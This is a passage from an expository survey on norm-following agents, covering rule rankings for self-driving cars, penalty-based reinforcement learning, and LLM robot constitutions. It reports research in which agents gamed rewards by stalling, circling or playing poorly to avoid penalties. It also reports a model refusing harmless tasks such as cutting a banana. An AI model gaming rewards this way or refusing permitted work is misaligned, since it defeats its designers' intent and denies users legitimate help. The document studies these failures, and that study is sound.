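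For any two trajectories, the weighted sum eventually agrees with the strict ranking, but the number of steps this takes depends on the pair. If one trajectory breaks the top rule by 0.1 less and the second rule by 5 more, the sum ranks them correctly once $5/k$ is below 0.1, which happens after step 50. If the difference on the top rule is only 0.001, it takes until after step 5,000. No fixed set of weights is right for every pair, so the weights on the lower rules have to keep shrinking. These weights can't start out tiny, because the lower rules would then have no influence on which side the car chooses.

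Penlington and colleagues prove that the search approaches points where no small change to the controls would reduce the violation of the top rule, at least to a first approximation. The rule-by-rule method has the same guarantee, but such a point may not be the best overall, and the proof doesn't extend to the lower rules. In a small test problem, the search found the best solution under the full ranking, and they report that it outperformed the rule-by-rule method in a driving case study. They leave open which kinds of problem guarantee such a result.

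The proof also requires scores that change smoothly as the controls change. Designers can write speed limits, lane keeping and stopping at red lights in this form. But a score for avoiding collisions usually depends on whichever road user is closest, and its slope can change abruptly when a different one becomes the closest. The method therefore needs a smooth approximation to handle collision avoidance, the rule that most designers would rank first.

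## Learning agents penalised for breaking norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz's cleaning robot could weigh its norms against one another because its planner had the exact probability of every outcome. A *model-free* learning agent starts without these probabilities and learns which actions lead to a high return by trying them and collecting rewards. It usually has a reward for its task already, so a designer who wants it to follow norms has to add them to that reward.

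In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and others introduced the *restraining bolt*, named after a Star Wars device that forces droids to obey. Their tool gives the agent extra reward when its behavior satisfies certain temporal logic formulas. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts the tool to social, legal and ethical norms. Its *normative restraining bolt* leaves the task reward in place and subtracts a penalty whenever the agent breaks a norm.

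They test it in a small computer game. A merchant crosses a map from its home to a market and can collect wood from trees and ore from rocks on the way. It earns points for each item it collects and for each item it unloads at the market, and loses points for unloading anywhere else. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, which never works. Without norms, the merchant learns to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits.

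### From a norm to a penalty

For each norm, the designer writes a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks that norm. The table uses the operators "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) and "until" ($\mathbf{U}$).

| Kind of norm | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Stay out of dangerous areas | $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{danger}$ |
| Conditional obligation | If bandits attack you in a dangerous area, unload your goods | $\mathbf{F}(\textit{danger} \wedge \textit{attack} \wedge \neg\textit{unload})$ |
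| Obligation with a deadline | After being at home, reach the market before sundown | $\mathbf{F}(\textit{home} \wedge (\neg\textit{market}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{sundown}))$ |
| Exception to a ban on taking wood | You may take wood if you have none | $\mathbf{F}(\textit{tree} \wedge \textit{extract} \wedge \neg\textit{hasWood})$ |

An agent violates the conditional obligation $O(\varphi/\psi)$ when $\mathbf{F}(\psi \wedge \neg\varphi)$ is true, meaning that at some point the condition holds and the required behavior doesn't. The designer handles the exception by offsetting the penalty for breaking the ban with an equally large bonus. When a merchant without wood takes some, the formula for the ban, $\mathbf{F}(\textit{tree} \wedge \textit{extract})$, and the formula for the exception both become true, so the agent receives both the penalty and the bonus.

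A program then turns each formula into a finite-state machine, much like the ones that tracked the survey robot's rounds. The machine for the deadline has three states, "nothing due", "market due" and "violated". Being at home moves it to "market due". Reaching the market before sundown moves it back to "nothing due", but if sundown comes first, it moves to "violated".

The program adds the current state of every machine to the state of the MDP, so that the reward can take earlier events into account. On the enlarged states, the reward is

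$$r'(s, q, a) = r(s, a) - \sum_i w_i\, v_i,$$

where $q$ lists the states of the machines, $w_i$ is the penalty for norm $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the step takes machine $i$ into its "violated" state and 0 otherwise. Any ordinary learning method can maximize this reward. Neufeld and colleagues use *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state.

Once an "eventually" formula is true, it stays true, so a machine that reached "violated" would normally remain there unless the program reset it. After the agent breaks a prohibition or misses a deadline, the program returns the machine to its first state. If the duty lasts over a period, such as staying quiet until a patient wakes up, the machine goes back only one step, because the duty still applies. The agent can then be penalised for a second violation, so it has a reason to avoid one. However, a missed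 deadline brings only one penalty, so after sunset the norm gives the merchant no reason to arrive late rather than not at all.

The machines also need a *labelling function*, which determines which facts, such as "at a tree" or "has wood", hold in each state. Writing one is easy in a game, but Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, describe a harder case in which a warehouse robot must pick up a particular object if it weighs less than a certain amount. A programmer has to write one test for whether the robot is close enough and another that looks up the object's ID and weight. The researchers argue that such tests are prone to errors, hard to reuse and hidden from anyone who reads the formula, and they propose putting the arithmetic into the formula itself.

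### Why the bolt doesn't pay for compliance

Malle and colleagues count only violations, which avoids a problem with the original restraining bolt. The bolt rewards compliance, and an agent complies with "if you are at a tree, don't take wood" whenever it isn't at a tree, so it would earn the reward at almost every step. In experiments, Neufeld and colleagues found that agents prolonged the game to collect more of these rewards and got stuck going round in circles.

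They work through an example. The merchant is in a dangerous area with a rock and a tree ahead of it, and there is a ban on taking wood. It gets 50 points for each item it collects, 100 for each item it unloads at the market, and $r$ points for every step at which it complies. The discount factor is 0.9. It has three main options:

- It can take only the ore and go to the market, which keeps it busy for 10 steps.
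- It can take the wood as well, which costs it $r$ points at one step.
- It can stay with the bandits and keep trying to escape. This breaks no norm and lasts 15 steps, after which the merchant loses 50 points and the game ends.

The first option beats the second only if $r$ is more than 103.1, and it beats the third only if $r$ is less than 60.0. So no reward for compliance is both large enough to protect the tree and small enough to get the merchant moving.

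A discount factor of 0.5 would allow a wide range of values for $r$, but it would make 100 points at a market ten steps away worth only a tenth of a point. Penalties solve the problem without changing the discount factor. If the merchant loses $r$ points for taking wood and earns nothing for leaving it, any penalty above 103.1 makes the first option best, because staying with the bandits no longer earns anything.

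### Three sets of norms for the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tried three sets of norms in the full game and trained the merchant for 5,000 games on each. They chose the penalties by trial and error.

The "pacifist" merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not unloading its goods when bandits attack it there. The duty to unload is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning that it applies only once the merchant has broken the norm against entering. The researchers forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it unloaded its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although it could have collected more on that route. If the norm had not been reset after the first violation, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

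The other two merchants also did what their norms required. One had to leave trees alone unless it had no wood, and it took wood exactly once. The other had to reach the market before sundown, and it chose a shorter, less profitable route. The paper shows each merchant's route after training but doesn't count violations, so it demonstrates that agents can learn the norms but not how reliably they do so.

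### Computing the penalties from a ranking

Trial and error becomes harder with every norm, especially when norms conflict. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, let the designer rank the norms and had an algorithm compute the penalties. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several reward functions instead of one. Here each norm is a separate objective, and so is the task. For each norm, the agent tries to keep the expected discounted number of violations low:

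$$D_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, v_{i,t}\right]$$

If norms don't conflict, one policy can minimise $D_i$ for every norm at once. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. If obeying one norm means breaking another, this condition fails and the ranking is needed. The agent then compares policies lexicographically by their expected violations, and there is always a policy that is best in this order.

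The guarantee covers the discounted total of violations, which can differ from the number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations after 10 and 11 steps together count as 0.66, so an agent that had to choose would pick the two later ones.

The algorithm has three stages:

1. It computes the policies that would be optimal under some set of penalties.
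2. It picks the one that fits the ranking.
3. It finds the smallest total of penalties under which this policy scores higher than all the others, by a small margin.

In the main test, the merchant has a norm to reach the market before sundown and a lower-priority norm to avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area. With only the norm against dangerous areas, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out. With both norms, it goes through the first dangerous area, avoids the next one and arrives before sundown.

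The algorithm set the penalty for lateness at 15.5 and the penalty for entering a dangerous area at 57.5, even though avoiding lateness is the more important norm.

| Policy | Times late | Dangerous areas entered | Points from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the direct road | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Take the road with more ore | 0 | 2 | 80 |

The ranking favors the direct road. To make it better than the road with more ore, the penalty for danger has to exceed 50, the value of the extra ore. If that penalty is 51, the direct road totals −21, so the penalty for lateness has to be more than 21, such as 22, to make staying near home worse. The lower-ranked norm needs the larger penalty because the task's points already reward going to the market, but they also reward entering the second dangerous area.

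For norms that don't conflict, we can compare the computed penalties with the ones that the researchers had chosen by hand.

| Norm | Chosen by hand, 2024 | Computed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas | 5 | 2.9 |
| Unload if attacked there | 120 | 67.7 |
| Don't take wood | 100 | 88.1 |

The hand-picked penalties were larger than necessary, which did no visible harm here. In a world with more chance events, excessive penalties could make an agent too cautious to do its task.

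Because the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, a designer can also suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero. In another test, the permission to take wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone and took wood from the second. After such a change, the designer may have to repeat the third stage of the algorithm, but not the first. However, no theorem covers behavior after a change, and estimates learned under the old norms may not be accurate under the new ones.

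The first stage takes the most computation. In the worst case, the number of policies it has to keep grows exponentially with the number of states, and each additional norm multiplies the number of states. For the two conflicting norms on this small map, the computation took about two and a half hours and needed a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

### Vegan Pac-Man, and blocking actions outright

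A designer could also prevent violations by removing forbidden actions from the agent's options. In *shielding*, a program uses temporal logic formulas and a simplified model of the environment to find actions that could lead to an unsafe state, and blocks them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) compared penalties with a simpler kind of blocking in a game called "Vegan Pac-Man".

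In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. In 2019, Ritesh Noothigattu and others added a rule against eating ghosts and taught it to an agent from demonstrations, which reduced violations to 0.03 per game. Neufeld expressed the rule as a duty to be benevolent. Like "be social" at the post office, "benevolent" has no full definition, but under the norms, eating a ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person isn't benevolent.

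At each step, a program called the normative supervisor passes the norms and the facts to a theorem prover, which determines the actions the norms forbid. The supervisor can block these actions during play, or penalize them during training and not intervene afterwards. Neufeld tested both methods on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost, over 1,000 games after training.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
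|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Blocking during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Blocking eliminated the violations but ruined the agent's play. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that finds out a private road is closed only when it gets there and has to turn back, when it could have chosen another route from the start. The comparison is somewhat unfair to blocking, because the agent had learned to play without it. An agent trained with the blocks in place could have learned to plan around them.

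The penalized agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Adding the supervisor reduced this to one ghost in 1,000 games, so the agent could have avoided nearly all of these violations but hadn't learned to. Training may not find the optimal policy, even when that policy is proven to minimize violations.

The two methods also respond differently when every action breaks some norm. A filter that removes all forbidden actions would leave the agent with nothing to do, much like the parcel robot with a hard constraint in a crowd. Neufeld's supervisor instead scores each action by how much it violates the norms and allows only the least bad ones. But it considers only the current step, so it can't keep the agent from reaching such a situation. A penalized agent keeps all its options and compares their expected total reward, including later penalties. It can learn to stay away from dilemmas,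 and it can accept a minor violation now to prevent a serious one later. If the penalties are too small, it may also commit an extra violation to gain points.

In a larger maze, Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. Without norms, the agent ate 1,669 ghosts in 1,000 games. It ate 43 with blocking, 34 with penalties, and 21 with both. Neufeld attributes the advantage of penalties over blocking to the agent learning to avoid these traps. That is plausible, but a difference of nine ghosts in 1,000 games could easily be chance.

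Neufeld also tried ranking the norm strictly above the score. On the small grid, this led to the same policy as the penalties. In the larger maze, Pac-Man stayed where he started, because there he ran no risk of eating a ghost.

### Pac-Man with neural networks

A table with an entry for every action in every state soon becomes too large to store. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the table with neural networks. The networks receive 83 facts about the game, such as where the ghosts are, along with the current state of each norm's machine.

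The algorithm that computes penalties from a ranking would take far too long here, and they argue that a strict ranking would be unsuitable in any case, since a self-driving car that put avoiding collisions first would never leave its garage. They therefore search for penalties that produce good behavior overall, which they measure like this:

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average score}}{\text{highest possible score}} + \sum_i b^{k_i}\, c_i$$

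Here $c_i$ is the share of possible violations of norm $i$ that the agent avoids, and $k_i$ is higher for more important norms. A very large $b$ reproduces a strict ranking. The researchers chose $b = 10$, so one percentage point of compliance with a norm counts as much as ten points with a norm one level below.

The experiments used several sets of norms in a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, one blue and one orange. One norm forbids eating ghosts, and a permission can make an exception for the blue one. Another norm, which conflicts with the ban and outranks it, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before he reaches 100 points. A contrary-to-duty obligation requires him to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. The table gives the results for a learning method called PPO.

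| Norms | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 of the ban, 0.73 of the duty to eat | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts except the blue one | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Eat one before 100 points, otherwise none | 0.036 of the duty, 1.03 of the ban | 82% | 909 |
| The same, and stand still afterward | 0.033 of the duty, 1.10 of the ban, 0.003 of standing still | 90% | 1,030 |

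(The figures in the first row are for an agent that didn't know the norms.)

When the two norms conflicted, Pac-Man should have eaten one ghost per game, and he averaged almost exactly that. He ate more than one in 5.6% of games. With only the ban in place, there were fewer violations than under two competing methods, which had 0.06 and 0.19 per game. Unlike this method, those two require a model of the game.

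A second learning method, DQN, handled the conflict badly. It won only 18% of its games and broke the duty to eat in 41% of them, but it ate ghosts in fewer than 10%. In about half the games, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, which can happen only if the game ends before he reaches 100 points. Penalizing violations removes the reward for stalling, but this deadline depends on the agent's own score, so an agent can avoid both penalties by playing poorly.

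Searching for penalties can take a lot of computation. The researchers tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and trained five agents on each combination. The longest training runs took around 5 hours on one processor core, so a single search could use 2,500 core-hours. The search also doesn't necessarily find the best penalties. When Pac-Man had to eat a ghost early but could eat only blue ones after that, a different set of penalties cut DQN's violations of both norms by more than half, with a slightly lower score.

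The researchers also gave the network images of the screen instead of facts. It learned the ban on eating ghosts very well, with 0.0009 violations per game, but it made more mistakes when only the blue ghost was allowed, because edible ghosts turn pale and their colors are hard to tell apart. Training on images failed for the sets with conflicting norms. Even with images, the network didn't have to recognize violations, since the game supplied the state of each norm's machine. A robot would have to get this information from its sensors, and mistakes would lead to undeserved penalties or unpunished violations.

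### Ranking values instead of norms

Neufeld and colleagues took the idea of computing penalties from Manel Rodriguez-Soto and others, who apply it to moral values. In February 2026, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues published a version for several values at once in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. Their example is a self-driving car with the values safety, comfort and achievement, meaning the car's own objective. Each value has its own reward function. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the method then combines these functions into a single objective that gives ethical considerations priority.

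The designer has to rank all the values, and the car's behaviour depends on the ranking. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), the only restriction is that achievement can never come first. If the designer ranks achievement above comfort, the car brakes hard to save time. If comfort ranks higher, the car drives gently and arrives late. The merchant's task, by contrast, always comes after its norms.

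The guarantee also depends on the reward function for each value. In earlier versions of the method, designers wrote these functions by hand, which Neufeld and colleagues see as a source of human error. A formula for a violation is easier to check than a table of points for safety. But the numerical approach can include considerations that the bolt would leave out, such as comfort, which would be hard to express as a list of violations.

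The computation required also limits this method. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used an artificial environment to measure how it grows with the number of values. Three values are few compared with the number of rules in a full rulebook.

### What remains of the ranking

The specification of an ordered bolt is qualitative in the sense that the designer supplies formulas and a ranking, and never has to decide how much ore a violation is worth. The agent, however, learns from a single number at each step, and the penalties in that number don't reveal the ranking. Lateness ranks above danger, for example, but its penalty is 15.5 while the penalty for danger is 57.5. The penalties don't measure how bad a violation is either. In the 2026 experiments, the search produced a penalty of 1,637 points for eating a ghost. When the researchers used the same search on the merchant game, it produced different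 penalties from the algorithm's but the same behavior.

The penalties also work only for the task and map that the algorithm used. In the invented example, if a higher ore price raised the reward for the road with more ore from 80 points to 200, the merchant would take that road and enter both dangerous areas, because a penalty of 51 would no longer outweigh the gain. The ranking would still be right, but the designer would have to compute new penalties. A self-driving car with a rulebook avoids this because it applies the ranking directly each time it compares two trajectories. However, it has to find a good trajectory quickly enough, whereas the merchant has done most of that work before it sets out.

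These methods preserve the formulas better than the ranking. Each norm has its own machine that runs while the agent acts, so a log can record which norm the agent broke and when. The ordered bolt also keeps a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, which could predict that the merchant will enter one dangerous area and arrive on time. The neural network version learns only from the combined reward, so it has no such estimates.

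Unlike a rulebook, however, the formulas don't capture how serious a violation is. Arriving a minute after sundown counts the same as arriving at midnight. A designer could add later deadlines, each with its own penalty, but every new deadline would need another machine and a place in the ranking.

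## Robots given goals and rules in plain language

The merchant and Pac-Man could follow norms only after a programmer had turned each norm into a formula and written a test for every fact in it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar reason roboticists gave in 2009 for not building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A *large language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, removes this obstacle because a designer can give it rules in ordinary sentences. A *vision-language model* also accepts images, so it can apply those rules to what a robot's camera shows. Researchers call a list of rules written this way a robot *constitution*.

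### Robots that choose their own tasks

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), an early example from Google DeepMind, describes robots that drove around four office buildings and chose their own tasks to collect training data. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks such as picking things up and wiping surfaces.

The robots' constitution began with rules adapted from Asimov's laws: a robot must not harm people, must obey orders unless that would harm someone, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. Safety rules discouraged the robots from interacting with people or animals and from handling sharp objects, fragile objects or electrical equipment. Other rules described the robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest load it could lift and its having only one arm. The last rule was to follow any human command given, such as "collect gardening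 tasks".

A robot chose a task like this:

1. It drove to a place with objects, where a vision-language model described the scene and listed five of them.
2. A language model received this description and the constitution, and proposed several tasks.
3. A language model checked each proposal against the constitution. It either assigned the task to a method of control, such as a person steering the arm remotely, or gave a reason to reject it.
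4. The program picked one of the accepted tasks at random.

The constitution therefore filtered tasks without ranking the ones it accepted, so the robot needed no score to choose between wiping a table and picking up a sponge. If the constitution rejected every task, the robot could try another scene, an option that a car about to crash doesn't have.

In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 to be unsafe or impossible. The check rejected 17 of these, but it also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The human operators rejected the other 14 unsafe or impossible tasks.

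They also set up five difficult scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and left the constitution out of one or both steps. The table gives the share of the remaining tasks that were safe and feasible.

| | No check | Check without the constitution | Check with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals made without the constitution | 18% | 15% | 57% |
| Proposals made with the constitution | 70% | 67% | 83% |

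Checking the proposals without any rules didn't help, so the improvement came from the rules and not from the extra check. Even with the constitution in both steps, 5 of the 30 remaining tasks were unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not follow its instructions, and kept human supervisors and conventional safety controls.

### Writing rules from imagined accidents

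Ahn and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, which limits a constitution to the dangers its writers think of. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, generated rules from situations. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed a change to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the new picture. The vision-language model then invented contexts for the picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. For one picture, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

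The contexts matter because the same instruction can be right for one robot and wrong for another. Cutting through a table leg with a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot, but not a butler robot clearing the table.

This process produces far more rules than anyone needs. To combine them into a constitution, a program goes through the list and adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it doesn't introduce an ethical conflict. A language model can then *amend* each rule. It generates a case in which following the rule would be wrong, changes the rule to handle that case, and repeats this until it finds no more cases. For example, a robot that took Asimov's first law literally might refuse to operate on a dying patient, because surgery injures people. The amended law requires the robot to minimize harm.

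That amendment turns a prohibition into something to minimize, without specifying how to measure it. After ten rounds, the rules also tend to become long, general and similar to one another.

### How often the model agrees with people

The researchers tested the constitutions on a collection of scenes called the ASIMOV benchmark. Some scenes are edited pictures like those used to generate the rules, but not the same ones. Others are photographs paired with instructions such as "Place finger under this", where the answer depends on the image. A third set consists of short stories based on injury reports from US hospitals. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and can either put up warning signs or leave without doing so. The last set contains dilemmas, some from science fiction.

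For each instruction, the model answers a yes-or-no question. With a constitution, the question is whether the instruction violates it. Without one, the question is whether the instruction is undesirable. The researchers compared the answers with the votes of human judges, who labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the validation set. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model:

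| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| "Do no harm" | 10 | 86.3% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% |
| A short text called "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% |

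A constitution can make the model's judgment worse, as the 32 generated rules did. The best generated constitution raised agreement by 4.1 percentage points, but it is as long as a short novel and did only 1.4 points better than "Do no harm". The comparison with "Do no harm" seems more informative to me, because the model without a constitution had to answer a different and vaguer question, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared 339 constitutions, so the best ones probably scored higher partly by luck.

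Three words can't contain much guidance about mandoline slicers or wet floors. To find out how much of the guidance was in the text, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to keep following its constitution. Agreement fell to 33.6% with no constitution and 61.3% with "Good Person". With the longest constitution it was still 80.9%. A specific rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" leaves little room for a model's own idea of goodness. (The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the longest constitution's results with and without this reversal.)

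Sermanet and colleagues argue that a shared constitution makes different models behave more alike. Their results on the hospital stories don't clearly support this. Without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 90.6%. Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's to 92.0%, so the gap between them grew from about 1 point to more than 4. A set of six generated rules raised both scores, to 94.7% for Gemini and 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo.

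The benchmark tests whether a model recognizes bad instructions, without having a robot carry them out. A robot at work also has to notice when a rule applies and find a better action.

### Newer robots and their rules

More recent models are better at following rules in some respects, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, the instructions include house rules that hold all week. A model that behaves well might be following those rules, or it might just know how people usually behave. To tell which, *LUDIUS* reversed the rules in 11 episodes and changed the scoring to match. Of 57 cases in which a model had passed an episode under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed rules in 56. A household with unusual customs could get a robot to follow them by editing a few sentences, whereas the post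 office robot needed a new line of code. The test covers only models that had already succeeded, and it doesn't show what happens when two house rules conflict.

Rules about a robot's body seem to be harder for models to follow. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents a second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, which includes instructions about a particular robot's limits, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated such constraints at least 30% of the time when it also had to reason about physics and images. A person told "don't lift more than 3 kilograms" can usually guess whether a full pot is too heavy, but a model has to estimate the weight from a picture, and a wrong estimate can lead it to break the rule even if it understood the sentence.

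*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot model that reasons about safety in words before it acts, while separate low-level systems avoid collisions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes its successor, released on July 30, 2026, in which one model interprets requests and plans the steps, and another turns each step into movements. A new benchmark tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe steps, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

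Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed only once the area was clear. They also report that the model scored higher on following safety instructions than the previous version and other leading models. Neither announcement mentions a constitution, but developers can give the model instructions in plain language. Google DeepMind's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, cautions that detecting people is still a research feature and not a guaranteed safety system.

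Many rules also depend on knowing how far a task has progressed, such as "don't leave the stove until the pan is off the heat". Hansen and Xu tested this by having the model sort video frames into five stages of completion. It chose the right stage 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. SONAR showed a similar weakness when it saluted people because a captain's hat was on the table.

### Where the numbers are

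A robot's constitution is qualitative in that its goals and norms are sentences. When the robot decides whether to pick up a knife, no program adds points for obedience and subtracts points for danger. An owner can read the rules, delete one, or write an exception without choosing a numerical weight.

The language model that interprets these sentences is itself trained using numbers. Developers adjust the model to reduce a numerical error in predicting text. Many then train it further with a reward fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. What the model treats as "harm" depends partly on this training, and the owner can't inspect that the way she can inspect the rules.

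The model's answers also come from probabilities. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues asked a model whether it was acceptable to use a knife on whatever was on a cutting board. They turned the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" into a *violation score*, which was 0% for a banana and 92% for a hand. This score measures how confident the model is that a rule has been broken, whereas a self-driving car's violation scores measure how serious the violation is. A robot that avoided the action with the highest score might therefore risk stabbing someone rather than commit a breach of etiquette that the model was sure about.

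The order of priority is less clear than in the other systems. Each of Asimov's laws gives way to those before it, and one of the generated rules puts other people's safety above the robot's own goals, but most of the generated rules state no priority and are numbered only for reference. A rulebook's planner compares ranks in a separate step that a programmer can check, but a language model has no such step and interprets any stated priority like any other sentence.

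These references let the model cite a rule when it explains an answer. In one test, it objected to leaving a kitchen with the stove on, cited the rule about fire hazards, and suggested turning the stove off first. The owner can check the cited rule, though the citation doesn't prove that the rule produced the answer.

### A smoke alarm behind a closed door

Suppose a toddler is alone in a kitchen with a pan on the stove. The door is closed, the parent is in the garden, and a household robot is in the hall when the smoke alarm goes off. The robot's constitution includes four rules that Sermanet and colleagues' method produced, slightly shortened here:

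- Avoid actions that could cause harm, distress or confusion to humans.
- Obtain consent before performing any actions.
- Don't hesitate to activate emergency systems or seek assistance if a situation becomes unsafe.
- Avoid touching door handles without adult supervision.

The rule about harm and distress is too vague to settle much. A robot bursting through the door could frighten the child, but staying in the hall could be far worse. SONAR used membership functions for vague words, which at least showed where "low" ended and "medium" began. Here the model decides how much distress matters, and the owner can find out how much only by watching the robot or asking it.

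The rules about consent and emergencies conflict if the robot can't reach the parent quickly, and the list doesn't specify which rule takes priority. The program that combined the rules was supposed to leave out conflicting ones, but these two look compatible until there is an emergency. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts can remain and leave better ways of detecting them to future work.

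The door-handle rule presumably exists to prevent accidents, but a robot that followed it strictly would leave the child in a room filling with smoke. Deleting the rule wouldn't be right for every building, since Sermanet and colleagues point out that a healthcare facility might want a person to supervise the robot at all times. Amending it could help, because a fire is an obvious exception. The new version might allow the robot to open doors "in an emergency", but the model would then have to decide what counts as one.

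A good model would probably open the door and call the parent. That would be right, but the model would be using common sense to override a written rule. Sermanet and colleagues think this is unavoidable, and that constitutions only work together with common sense. In their own demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because it was fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg because it was a living thing. They regard the egg case as a moral question on which people disagree.

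The drawback is that an owner can't rely on the written rules alone. If the model may ignore the door-handle rule when it seems pointless, it may also ignore a rule whose purpose it fails to infer, such as one to keep a door shut because the cat is recovering from surgery.

### What a robot has to know to settle a conflict

In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) ask what an agent needs to know when it faces a conflict it wasn't prepared for. They distinguish rules that contradict each other from rules that are compatible in principle but can't all be satisfied in a particular situation, for example because there isn't enough time. Uncertainty can also cause or worsen conflicts. The paper concentrates on conflicts that depend on the situation, because designers can often find contradictions in advance.

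Their process has five steps. The agent recognizes that the conflict is new, identifies its type, looks for relevant information, compares possible courses of action and picks one, and monitors whether that action resolves the conflict. They illustrated the process with four scenarios about an autonomous naval ship and simulated three of them.

In one scenario, the ship is returning to port under urgent orders when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. It can turn back and search, but it may run out of fuel. Jones and colleagues first used a policy that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of getting home. Over 1,000 simulations, a well-chosen policy seemed to balance the two sensibly. But in some runs the ship found the sailor and then left, because the fuel had become more valuable than the rescue. Most people would consider that monstrous, even if they accept that a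 search must end at some point. A policy that might give up the search but never abandoned a sailor it had seen did nearly as well overall. The agent's policy therefore has to account for the change in duty once the sailor is seen, which a fixed weight on "rescue" can't do.

In the second scenario, ranking the rules doesn't help. Pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship has the same duty to all four but can reach only one in time. Jones and colleagues compared going to the nearest ship, going to the one with the highest ransom, and going where the ship could expect to prevent the most ransom, given its chance of arriving in time. The last method prevented the most ransom on average, as expected, since that is what it maximizes. It also turns a duty into a calculation that leaves out any harm to the crews. Still, it is hard to see how the ship could choose sensibly without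 comparing the four cases in some way.

Next, a memo from command reports that ships of all sizes are getting water cannons, which are fairly effective against pirates. In the simulation, two of the four merchant ships have them. If the naval ship ignores the memo, it sometimes protects a ship that could have defended itself and leaves a defenseless one to the pirates. The agent needs to update its picture of the situation but also consider the source of the information, because a random social media post shouldn't have the same effect as an official memo.

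The last scenario has no simulation results. A ship has to stop a pirate attack and also inspect an unidentified object drifting nearby, which may be impossible to find again. The ship sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon and goes after the pirates. The crew would normally use the drone to track lifeboats, so the agent has to recognize that the drone can serve another purpose. The household robot could try a similar solution and call the parent on the phone while it opens the door.

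From these cases, Jones and colleagues derive seven kinds of knowledge. Four concern the world:

- which rules apply, and whether people treat them as duties or as costs to weigh;
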